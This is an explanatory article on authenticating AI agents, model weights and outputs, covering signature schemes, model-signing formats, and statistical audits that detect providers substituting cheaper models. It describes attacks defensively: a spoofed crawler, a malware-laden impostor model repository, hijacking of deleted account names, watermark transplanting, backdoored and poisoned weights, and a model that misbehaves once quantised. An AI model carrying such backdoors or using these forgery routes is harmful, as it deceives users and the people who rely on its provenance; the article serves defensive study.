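# Authenticating AI agents, model weights and AI outputs against forgery

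## Signatures, keys and the ways to forge

Authentication means checking that something comes from its claimed source. In artificial intelligence, this mostly applies to agents (programs that act online for a person or company), model weights (the files of numbers that hold what a model has learned) and outputs such as text, images and recordings. The person or program that checks a claim of origin is called the verifier, and a forger is anyone who tries to make a verifier accept a false one.

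In August 2026, automated scanners were visiting websites under the name ClaudeBot, the name of the crawler that the AI company Anthropic uses to read web pages. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, found that the name matched Anthropic's "character for character". The scanners also used five other AI crawler names, came from 824 addresses, and requested files where websites keep passwords and private keys. None of those addresses appeared on the lists that the real crawlers' owners publish.

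A model file can carry a false name just as easily. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an impostor of the genuine repository, openai/privacy-filter, soon appeared at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* that the impostor copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The impostor reached first place on the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a count that HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated.

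Genuine material can also be falsely labelled as AI-generated. After a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on March 1, 2026, a user on X posted coloured "heatmaps" over the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari's pictures and called the pictures very likely AI-generated. Specialists who examined the heatmaps for anlen and Alimardani (2026), in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, doubted that they came from any real forensic tool, and a second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later. A forger can also make a working detector mislabel a genuine picture. In a test described in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026), researchers copied an image generator's watermark, a hidden signal that marks its output, onto an authentic picture of a poison frog, and the detector classified the picture as AI-generated.

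Of these cases, only the frog test involved breaking a technical protection. The scanners, the repository and the heatmaps relied on people judging by name or appearance. Digital signatures are meant to give people something more reliable to check.

### Hashes and signatures

A signature scheme starts from a hash, a short fixed-length digest of a file or message. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and any change to the input changes the result. HiddenLayer listed digests for two versions of the malicious loader script. The versions did nearly the same thing, but one digest begins 6db01158 and ends 4d5b79b1, while the other begins 6d5b1b7b and ends ffcfea7c. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a verifier who has the right digest can check a download of any size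 by computing its hash and comparing the results.

The difficulty is getting the right digest. A forger who can replace the file on a web page can usually replace the digest printed beside it. The fake repository had a function named "_verify_checksum_integrity" that fetched the malware without comparing any digests.

A digital signature ties a message to a key that the forger does not have. A signature scheme consists of three procedures. The first generates a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer gives out. The second uses the private key to produce a signature for a message. The third uses the public key to check the signature against the message, then accepts or rejects the signature.

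Ed25519 is a widely used scheme of this kind; the software developer Simon Willison published the headers of a request that ChatGPT's agent had signed with it in August 2025. It works with points on an elliptic curve, starting from a fixed point B that everyone knows. Multiplying a point by a whole number is quick, and nobody knows a feasible way to work backwards on an ordinary computer from the resulting point to the number. The private key yields a secret number a, and the public key is the point A = a·B. To sign a message M, the signer

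1. derives a one-time secret number r and computes R = r·B;
2. hashes R, A and M together to get a number h;
3. computes s = r + h·a (the arithmetic wraps around at a large fixed prime) and publishes the pair (R, s) as the signature.

The verifier recomputes h from R, A and M, then tests whether s·B = R + h·A. For a genuine signature the two sides are equal, because s·B = r·B + h·a·B. If someone has changed a single letter of M, h changes and the test fails. The published s does not reveal a, because the equation for s has two unknowns, r and a.

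### What "unforgeable" means

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, set the standard that cryptographers still use. The definition takes the form of a game. The forger receives the public key and may then ask the signer to sign any messages M₁, M₂, … it likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. At the end it must output a message M* with a signature σ*. It wins if the check accepts σ* and M* is not among the messages it had the signer sign. The scheme is unforgeable if, for every forger with a feasible running time,

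Pr[the check accepts (M*, σ*) and M* is new] ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys, and "feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. The term negl(λ) is a quantity that, as λ grows, eventually falls below every inverse polynomial in λ, such as 1/λ³. Seurin's *Signatures* uses the modern name for this property, existential unforgeability against chosen-message attacks. "Existential" means that forging a signature on any new message counts as success, even if the message is meaningless. The best known attacks on Ed25519 need about 2¹²⁸ steps on ordinary computers.

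The definition deliberately favors the forger. Lecture slides from TU Graz, an Austrian technical university, rank a forger's possible goals from obtaining the private key (hardest) to producing any valid signature that nobody has seen before (easiest). They also rank the forger's access, from the public key alone to signatures on messages of its choice. The standard definition assumes the strongest access and counts every success as a break except a second valid signature on a message the signer has already signed, which a stricter version covers.

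Services that sign automatically come close to giving a forger signatures on request. The signature on the request that Willison recorded covers, among other things, the website and path the agent was visiting, so whoever tells the agent which page to open chooses part of a message that OpenAI's key signs.

### How a verifier comes to trust a key

Checking a signature assumes that the verifier has the right public key. Anyone can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second and claim that it belongs to OpenAI. At some point the verifier has to accept a key, a list or a chip without further proof, and this is called the root of trust.

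The oldest arrangement on the web uses certificates. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. A higher authority may certify that authority's key. The verifier checks each signature up the chain until it reaches an authority on a trust list it already holds. Web browsers check websites this way. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard attaches signed records of origin to media files, uses the same kind of certificate with its own trust list. C2PA (2025) explained that it needed a separate list because only trusted parties should be able to issue such records, and that any certificate authority meeting its published requirements can join.

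A trust list lets a verifier check signers it has never encountered. But the verifier then depends on every authority on the list, because if one careless authority certifies a false name, every verifier that uses the list will accept it. An authority can revoke a bad certificate before it expires, but this protects only verifiers that check for revocations.

A company can also publish its keys at its own web address. The request that Willison recorded gave https://chatgpt.com as its signer's address. A verifier who fetches the keys from there trusts that whoever controls chatgpt.com speaks for OpenAI, and relies on the certificates that browsers use to secure the connection. The published lists of crawler addresses that GreyNoise consulted require the same trust. This arrangement needs no new authority, but the verifier must know which address is the right one. A signer at a similar-looking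 address would pass every cryptographic test, and a verifier could mistake it for the real one, as people did when they downloaded from Open-OSS instead of openai.

For a chip, the manufacturer is the root of trust. It places a private key inside each processor and certifies the matching public key, so that the processor can sign statements about the software it is running (attestation). The verifier trusts the manufacturer's key and the manufacturer's ability to keep secrets inside the chip.

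### Public checks and secret checks

Message authentication schemes, which are older than signatures but related to them, use one shared secret key both to produce the proof of origin and to check it, so anyone who can check a proof can also forge one. The textbook chapter *Digital signatures* distinguishes signatures by their key structure, which lets only the signer sign but lets anyone with the public key verify.

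Most watermark detectors use shared keys. In the scheme that Wang, Sun and colleagues describe in *Reject and Report* (2026), the generator uses a secret key to place the watermark, and the detector needs the same key to find it. A platform, fact-checker or regulator must therefore send its image to the key holder and trust the answer. Publishing the key would let anyone run the detector, but it would also let anyone add the watermark to any image.

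Outsiders cannot settle a disputed answer themselves. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini whether SynthID, Google's watermarking system, had detected Google's AI in a doctored photograph, and got inconsistent answers. The reporters could not repeat the test because they had no key.

Google has since opened a SynthID detector to anyone who logs in, but Google still controls the result. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that the tool labelled five apparently genuine pictures, all shared by British politicians, as made or edited with Google AI, though Full Fact could not rule out small AI edits it had not noticed. After Full Fact contacted Google, the company updated the tool, and the same pictures came back as "Unsure". Google had changed how it reported faint signals, which is legitimate because any statistical test for watermarks involves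 a trade-off between missed watermarks and false detections. A signature check involves no such trade-off, and two verifiers who run it correctly on the same public key, message and signature get the same result.

### Four routes of forgery

The unforgeability game assumes that the forger lacks the private key, the scheme is built correctly, and the verifier runs the check. Real forgers can work outside these assumptions, and their methods fall into four groups.

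1. Getting the key. Someone who steals a company's rubber stamp can approve any invoice. A private key is often just a file, and private keys were among the things that the false ClaudeBot asked websites for. GreyNoise observed the requests and could not tell whether any site had handed over a file.

2. Getting an honest signer to sign something false. A manager signs a stack of expense claims without reading them, and one is invented. The signature is genuine. In the game this does not even count as forgery, because the signer did sign that message.

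3. Exploiting a flaw in the scheme, software or hardware. A cheque has a gap in front of the amount, and someone writes an extra digit in it; the signature below is still real. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, warn that one programming error can make the most secure system completely insecure. Ed25519 offers a good illustration. If faulty software uses the same r for two different messages, subtracting one signature from the other gives s₁ − s₂ = (h₁ − h₂)·a. Everything in that equation except a is public, so anyone can solve for the secret number and sign at will. (Correct Ed25519 software avoids this by computing r from a secret and the message.) The transplanted watermark on the frog also took this route, since nothing tied the signal to the picture it was first placed in.

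4. Reaching a verifier who does not check. A receptionist lets in anyone wearing a courier's jacket. A website that admits ClaudeBot by name alone does the same. The 824 addresses sat in 795 separate networks, so an administrator could not have blocked them as a group, yet a comparison with the published address lists would have exposed every one.

One route can lead to another. The repeated r, for example, is a software flaw that exposes the key. The routes also need different remedies. Stronger mathematics would not have stopped the false crawler, the false repository or the heatmaps, which all used the fourth route.

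### A valid signature on a false statement

The second route works because a signature proves who signed a statement but not that the statement is true. Suppose the owner of the Open-OSS account had generated a key pair and signed every file in the repository. A user who checked the signatures against that account's public key would have confirmed that the files came from the holder of the key and had not been altered since signing. The copied description would still have been false, and the loader would still have installed a password stealer.

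C2PA states explicitly that its signed records have this limit. A successful check means that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that its signer is on a trust list. C2PA makes no judgment on whether the contents are "true". The gap is wider for agents, because a verifier also wants to know how the agent will behave. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a credential can establish what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do, since the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

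A genuine watermark can also mislead people who read more into it than it records. AFP fact-checkers, in Dawn's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, found Google's watermark in a widely shared picture of a US pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. A video of the same scene and satellite images of the location indicated that the encounter was real, and the fact-checkers found an earlier, blurry version of the photograph that their tools classified as authentic. Someone had probably used Google's AI to sharpen it. The watermark correctly identified the software, but it did not prove that the encounter never happened.

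## Signing the files of a model

A published model is usually a folder containing one or more large files that hold the weights, a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and a tokenizer file with the table that turns text into the numbers the model reads. A developer signing the folder has to decide what the signature should cover.

If the developer signs each file separately, an attacker can combine the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another, and every signature will still be valid. If the developer signs a single archive of all the files, even a small correction to the configuration file means signing and distributing the whole archive again, and the weights are often tens of gigabytes. *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (Red Hat, 2025) gives both problems as reasons why the usual ways of signing software suit models badly.

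In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a format that avoids both. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes a single signature over a manifest that lists every file and its hash.

### From folder to signature

The signing program works through the folder in four steps.

1. It hashes every file. It can split a very large file into pieces and hash them in parallel.
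2. It writes the manifest, which pairs each file's path with its digest.
3. It signs the manifest with the signer's private key and puts the manifest and signature into one envelope.
4. It adds the material that a verifier will need, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves everything as a small separate file, normally model.sig, beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.

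For files f₁ … fₙ at paths p₁ … pₙ, the manifest is M = {(p₁, H(f₁)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))} and the signature is σ = Sign(sk, M), where H is the hash function and sk the private key. The verifier checks σ against M with the expected signer's public key. It then builds M′ in the same way from the files on its own disk and accepts the model only if M′ = M.

The public key inside a model.sig file made with an ordinary key pair proves nothing by itself, because a forger can put one there too, so the verifier has to know in advance whose signature to expect. The OpenSSF format's reference software can therefore sign a model with default settings but has no default settings for checking one, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). (Sigstore is the open-source signing project that maintains the software.)

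### Three files and what can happen to them

Suppose a developer signs a folder containing three files: config.json, tokenizer.json and model.safetensors, which holds the weights. An attacker alters the folder before a user downloads it.

| What the attacker does | Signature on the manifest | Comparison with the files on disk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one byte of the weights | Valid | Digest of model.safetensors differs | Rejected |
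| Swaps in the tokenizer of an older release | Valid | Digest of tokenizer.json differs | Rejected |
| Swaps the tokenizer and edits the manifest to match | Invalid | Everything matches | Rejected |
| Swaps the tokenizer and re-signs with the attacker's own key | Valid only under the attacker's key | Everything matches | Rejected if the verifier insists on the developer's key |
| Adds a fourth file, loader.py | Valid | One path too many | Rejected |
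| Adds loader.py, and the user has chosen to ignore unlisted files | Valid | Extra path skipped | Accepted |

One signature covers the whole list of files because separate signatures would not detect the swapped tokenizer. The older tokenizer is a genuine file from the same developer, so its own signature would still be valid.

Version 1.1.0 of the software added the option to ignore unlisted files, according to Sigstore's *Releases* page. The option is convenient because download tools and version-control programs often leave their own files in a folder. An extra file does no harm if nothing opens it. But the fake Privacy Filter repository used a file called loader.py to fetch its malware, and a successful check with this option would not have protected a user who then ran an unlisted file like that.

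Signers can also leave files unprotected. Since the same version, the program has recorded which paths the signer chose to ignore and can skip them automatically during verification. Anyone can then change those files and the model will still pass the check. The exceptions may be harmless, as with the two version-control paths that IBM tells users of its Granite models to ignore, but a verifier would have to read the list to find out.

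Version 1.0 of the checking software also had a bug. Its command-line program could find a bad signature and still report that verification had passed, with the exit code for success. A script that relied on that code would have accepted every change in the table. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### Holding the key

In the simplest arrangement, the developer generates and looks after its own key pair. Verifiers need an authentic copy of the public key, and a thief who copies the private key can sign as the developer until every verifier learns of the theft. Developers can lower that risk by keeping the private key in a hardware device that signs files without releasing the key.

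An organisation can instead sign with a certificate from an internal or public certificate authority, which lets it replace a signing key without contacting every verifier. An attacker who steals the certificate's private key can still forge signatures.

Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived signing key. A developer logs in through Google, GitHub, Microsoft or another accepted provider, which issues a token confirming the account. The signing program generates a new key pair for this one signature and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the login identity, such as a company email address. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The program signs the manifest, records the signing in Rekor, and discards the private key. Rekor is Sigstore's transparency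 log, a public record that its operator can add to but cannot secretly change.

Users can still verify the model long after the certificate has expired because the model.sig file also holds the details of the log entry, including its time. The verifier uses that time to check whether the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

The verifier also needs evidence that the entry is in the log. Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single digest, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the log supplies the neighbouring digest at each level. That takes about log₂ n digests for n entries, or 30 for a billion. The verifier recomputes the root from the entry and these digests and compares it with the root that the log has signed.

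The log matters most when someone misuses a login. If an employee, or a thief with an employee's password, signs a malicious model under the company's identity, all the checks will pass, but signing leaves a public entry that the company can find. The log exposes the release only to a company that is watching, and users who download the model before the company notices are unprotected. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore overstates this protection in presenting it as a way to keep a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. In October 2025 Sigstore was advising signers to monitor the log while still developing a tool to do it for them.

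Sigstore also certifies any account that logs in correctly, including one at a similar-looking address, so verifiers have to compare both the identity and the login provider with the ones they expect.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows the "Signed" badge on a page for Meta's Llama 3.1. Because NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, a check against its certificate shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but not whether they match Meta's own release. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, using its own login provider, and calls the feature experimental. Google has been working on signing for Kaggle, its data-science site. Maruseac (2025) announced a conference talk on that work, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype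 in which the site signs models on upload and displays their status. Such a signature shows that the files have not changed since upload, but the uploader may have changed them before.

Users of NVIDIA's and IBM's models have to check signatures manually. An NVIDIA user installs the tool, downloads the model and the signature with separate commands, downloads the certificate and runs the check. The certificate comes from NVIDIA's own servers, so the check gives little protection if the user downloads both the model and the certificate from a compromised service in one session. A certificate saved earlier is a better root of trust. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks signatures when companies deploy models on Kubernetes, a common system for managing software on servers, but an administrator has to install the add-on.

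Whether models on Hugging Face are signed is by far the larger question, since Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025. Nobody appears to have published a count for 2025 or 2026 of how many are signed. The developer of *modelvet*, a small tool that scans downloads and looks for signatures, calls model signing "essentially unadopted" there, and adds that a script cannot find out through the site's standard download functions whether a model passed the site's malware scan. The remark is undated and comes from someone promoting a remedy, though nothing in the companies' announcements contradicts it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which measured Hugging Face alongside three registries for ordinary software, found that compulsory signing raises the number of signatures, but the model-signing schemes above are voluntary.

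Low adoption weakens existing signatures. An attacker who alters a signed model can delete model.sig, and the result looks like any other unsigned model to a user who does not know that this developer signs. Signing therefore protects against alteration by a distributor only when users expect a signature and refuse the model without one, although the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wrote in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that signing "completely eliminated" this risk. The coalition also recommends that repositories check signatures themselves and consider rejecting models whose signatures are invalid or whose folders contain files missing from the manifest. This would move the work from millions of users to a few sites, but users would have to trust those sites.

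### False names on model repositories

The fake Privacy Filter repository would have failed a signature check against OpenAI's identity, but few victims would have thought to run one because they believed they had found OpenAI's page. The attackers' instructions told them to run start.bat or loader.py, which printed fake training output before fetching the malware. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-like patterns, so its popularity was not a reliable guide either.

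The site could have stopped this by requiring OpenAI's signature on anything presented as OpenAI's model, but such a rule is hard to write. Many volunteers legitimately publish compressed copies of well-known models under their own names, so a missing signature from the original developer is not a sign of fraud. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same loader under the account anthfu. One was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and others had names ending in GGUF, a common format for compressed copies.

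An attacker can also distribute a forged model under the correct name. Programs fetch models from Hugging Face by account and model name, and in 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. Google's Vertex AI, a service for running models in the cloud, still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model with hidden code. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained control of the container that ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to model names vulnerable to this takeover.

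If the owner only deletes the account, users get some warning because downloads stop working. If the owner first moves the model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name and downloads continue. An attacker who then registers the deleted account's name breaks the redirection, and programs start to fetch the attacker's model without interruption. Google responded to Unit 42's report with daily scans that block orphaned models from deployment.

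A signature would have worked well here, because the new holder of a Hugging Face name does not have the old holder's signing key or company login, and an automatic check against either would have rejected the replacement. Unit 42 recommends an easier measure called pinning, in which the user requests a specific revision of the repository by its identifier. The replacement does not contain that revision, so the download fails. Pinning does not help someone choosing a model for the first time, who still has to learn which revision is genuine.

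Signatures would have helped least in the case described in *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*. A researcher registered an organisation account in the name of a real company, and the company's own employees found it and joined. The employees were deceived about who ran the account, but if they had signed models and uploaded them there, the signatures would have been genuine.

### Signed weights can still be bad

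A model with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular phrase or pattern appears in the input. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count poisoned training data among the supply-chain risks of open models, and a developer who unknowingly trains on such data will sign the resulting model.

Someone inside the company can also alter the weights after training and before release. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises signing as early as possible, and again at publication. If the two manifests differ, someone changed the files in between. Comparing them does not reveal problems introduced during training. Signing ordinary software has the same weakness. The malware in the SolarWinds attack carried a valid signature, and HiddenLayer cites the case to explain why signing cannot replace scanning.

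Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on smaller machines, and fine-tuning trains the model further on new data. Both change the weight files, so the original signature no longer matches, and the digests of the old and new files have no recognisable relation. Whoever made the copy can sign it and include the original's digest in the new record, but a verifier must still trust the copier's claim that one came from the other. For a quantised copy, a verifier who has the original weights could repeat the conversion with the same tool and settings and compare digests, provided the tool gives identical output each time. Repeating a fine-tuning run is much harder, which is one reason researchers examine a model's behaviour to test whether it was derived from another model.

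An accurate record of how a model was derived does not show that the model is safe. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) describes an attack in which a model looks harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantised. The draft reports a success rate of 88.7% without giving a reference. In such a case, the signed original, the conversion and the record linking them could all be genuine.

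### Attesting a model's whole life

Several proposals would extend signing from the finished files to everything that produced them. The Coalition for Secure AI sets out three levels: signing the files, linking each model's signature to those of the models it came from, and adding structured records of how the developer trained and tested it. Users would still decide which signers to believe and would stop believing any who had lied. In *OMS model signature and other attestations* on GitHub, ralphbean discusses how model signatures could accompany build records and lists of components, since all three can use the same envelope.

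Sharif's draft goes furthest, defining a chain of up to five signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantised version, the deployment on a server and each answer. Every record after the first contains the hash of an earlier one, so a verifier can trace an answer back to the training data. For the first record, the developer hashes every training document and builds a Merkle tree like the one in Rekor. The developer can later prove to an auditor that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the rest.

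The proof cannot show that the developer left nothing out of the list, or that training used the listed documents at all. The weights record contains the hash of the training record, but the developer puts it there, and no calculation connects the documents to the weights. Sharif's sample record also has fields stating that all data is licensed and that the number of suspicious documents is zero. A signature would make the developer answerable for these statements, which is useful in a lawsuit or an audit, but it would not show that they are true. A later link, showing that a server runs the signed weights, requires evidence from the hardware.

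The draft's defence against poisoned quantisation also looks weak. It records the rounding error in each layer and treats unusually large errors as a warning. But normal rounding shifts most weights slightly, and an attacker could prepare the original model so that these shifts bring out the bad behaviour without any unusually large error.

Sharif, of CyberSecAI, submitted the draft as an individual in March 2026, and that version was set to expire on October 2, 2026. Anyone may post a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and posting one does not mean the organization endorses it. Sharif acknowledges that whoever obtains a provider's root key could forge the entire chain, and suggests guarding the key with secure hardware and procedures that require several people. A provider controls its own root key and could use it to sign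 false claims about its training data, so the chain protects users mainly against outsiders.

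## Identifying a model by its behaviour

A signature on a model's files helps only people who have the files, and most customers don't. They pay a provider for a named model, send text to its interface and read the reply. This allows model substitution, in which the provider charges for the named model but answers with one that costs less to run, such as a smaller, older or compressed model.

Under full substitution, every answer comes from the other model. Under partial substitution, the provider sends it only a fraction ρ of requests, so the customer's answers come from the mixture

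Q = (1 − ρ)·P + ρ·R,

where P is the distribution of answers from the named model and R is that of the substitute.

A single answer seldom identifies a model, because models generate text partly at random and many models can produce the same sentence. Auditors therefore send many prompts and run a hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis that the provider is honest. They reduce the answers to one number, the statistic, and calculate how often an honest provider would produce a number at least that extreme. If that would happen less than, say, 5% of the time, they flag the provider. The false-alarm rate is the chance of flagging an honest provider, and the power is the chance of flagging a dishonest one. Both figures are needed to judge a test, because a test that never flags anyone has no false alarms but also no power.

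### Comparing two sets of answers

If you ask a language model to pick a colour or a number at random, it will favour some choices, and different models favour different ones. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use this to audit relays, which resell access to other companies' models. They collect 1,000 reference answers to each of five multiple-choice prompts, usually from the model's developer, and 50 answers to each from the relay. For each prompt they compute Pearson's chi-squared statistic,

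χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected,

where the expected counts assume that both sources share the same preferences. Suppose the genuine model answers "blue" 600 times in 1,000 and the relay does so 20 times in 50. The pooled rate is 59%, so an honest relay should have said "blue" about 29.5 times. The statistic comes to 7.9, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 200 honest audits. A final formula combines the five results so that one very strong result can outweigh four weak ones.

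Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, and the average p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large under honest service) was below 0.005 for every pair. For the four claimed models they studied at different budgets, 250 requests, costing between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. Both results are for full substitution.

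Partial substitution is harder to detect because most answers are genuine. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random digits or strings and look for "tells", meaning answers that the genuine model would almost never give. If a fraction q of the substitute's answers are tells, m requests produce none with probability (1 − ρq)ᵐ, ignoring the few that the genuine model gives. Keeping that below δ takes about

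m = ln(1/δ) / (ρq)

requests. With ρ = 10%, q = 0.5 and δ = 5%, that is 60. Halving ρ doubles the number. If the substitute gives no distinctive answers and only shifts the frequencies of ordinary ones, the number grows with 1/ρ², and halving ρ quadruples it.

With 80 requests, the IRIS method detected 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The average power covers 218 of 272 pairs of commercial models. In the other 54 pairs, the models were too alike for a cheap test. Many of these pairs were models from the same family, which a dishonest provider might well prefer as substitutes.

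### Ranking answers to ordinary prompts

A provider can easily notice repeated requests for random digits. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts from real conversations instead. Its test needs the genuine model's weights, so it works only for openly released models.

1. The auditor sends each of 100 prompts to the provider once and takes one answer.
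2. The auditor runs the genuine model locally and generates 100 answers to each prompt.
3. Each answer gets a score. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and ranks every possible next token by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
4. For each prompt, the auditor records the fraction r of local answers that score below the provider's answer, breaking ties at random.

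If the provider is running the genuine model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, and the 100 values of r spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a substitute they tend to bunch. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of the n values.

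Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%. For copies of three models quantised to 4 bits, the averages were between 0.39 and 0.64. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral they were 0.049, about the rate at which a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag an honest provider. The test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt (instructions the provider adds before the customer's text) that disabled the model's safety training, where the averages were at least 0.86.

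### Honest providers that fail the tests

All these tests compare the provider with a reference model running in one configuration, but an honest provider may use a different configuration. It may change the temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is), penalise repeated words, add a system prompt, switch off the model's reasoning steps, or store the weights in 8 bits instead of 16. These changes alter the distribution of the model's answers, which is all the tests measure, so a provider can fail a test while running the model the customer paid for.

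Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, ran six published tests on honest coding services that claimed the model Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations taken from the model's documentation and common practice. Every test falsely accused the honest service in at least one of them. Three, including the rank-based test and IRIS, rejected every audit of a service with reasoning switched off. (IRIS does cope with temperature. Zhang and colleagues found that a temperature change made it estimate a 4% substitution rate, against 53% for a real swap.)

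Collecting more data makes false alarms more common when an audit compares a model with only its default configuration. When Lu and colleagues tested part of their own evidence this way, the false alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew fourfold. The difference between configurations is real, so a larger sample makes it easier to detect.

Some honest configurations differed more from the default than altered models did, so tolerating small differences is not a reliable remedy. Three honest configurations had median distances of 4.6 to 13.5 standardised units from the default, compared with 1.7 to 3.1 for three altered copies of the model. A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest configuration missed all three altered copies and caught only 26.3% of substitutions overall.

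In CertClaim, the claim instead lists the permitted configurations. The auditor runs the genuine model in each one, six to nine per model, and rejects the claim only if the evidence rules out all of them. The evidence includes how the agent works through coding tasks and how it answers separate probe questions. CertClaim combines all the evidence for each configuration before comparing configurations. Otherwise a substitute could pass by matching one configuration in its coding and another in its probe answers. In one experiment, a 4-bit copy running in a permitted configuration evaded a third of the audits when each kind of evidence was compared with its own best-matching configuration, and none when a single configuration had to match all the evidence.

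### Counting improbable answers

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the same problem for ordinary text. It starts from the observation that an honest change of settings shifts all the answers a little, while partial substitution leaves most answers unaffected and makes a few very improbable. The auditor again needs the genuine weights, but sends each prompt only once.

1. For every token in an answer, compute its surprisal sₜ, the negative logarithm of the probability that the genuine model gives it. Subtract the surprisal Hₜ that the model would produce on average at that point, add up the differences, and divide by their standard deviation: z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²), where T is the assumed temperature and σₜ² the variance of the surprisal. An ordinary answer has z near 0.
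2. Try every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one at which the z values of all the answers add up closest to zero. This absorbs any change that moved the whole batch.
3. Count the answers whose z is still above 3.
4. Compare the count with a threshold. To set it, simulate honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, find the count that each exceeds only 5% of the time, and take the largest.

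With 200 requests, the threshold fell between 5 and 8 improbable answers. The test uses the largest threshold because the null hypothesis is now "some legitimate configuration produced these answers", so it must not flag any legitimate configuration.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses in all. They tested 26 honest endpoints (one provider's service for one model), 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B-it, with short answers under fixed settings and longer answers under each provider's defaults. The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on every endpoint, within their limit of 0.10. Staying within that limit depended on knowing which settings honest providers use. When they removed word-repetition penalties from the list of legitimate configurations, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 0.269.

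To measure power, they mixed answers from substitute models into genuine ones. With 10% of answers substituted and 200 requests, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 0.99. All three failures involved substituting Qwen3.6-27B for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B, at 10% of requests | Answers | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
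| Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | Short | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | Long | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Short | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Long | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | Short | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family | Short | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On long answers from the developer's platform, the test's power never exceeded 0.07, even when the old model wrote a quarter of them. The test could detect the same old model on another host, so the platform's default settings may happen to produce text that is also probable under the new model.

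An auditor can repeat the test to reduce the chance of a miss, though this does not help where power is zero. If two audits are independent and each has power 0.69, both miss with probability 0.31², or about 10%. A single audit using the same 400 requests does slightly better in that setting, missing 7%. Repetition also produces more false alarms, since an honest endpoint that fails one audit with probability 0.069 would fail at least one of two about 13% of the time.

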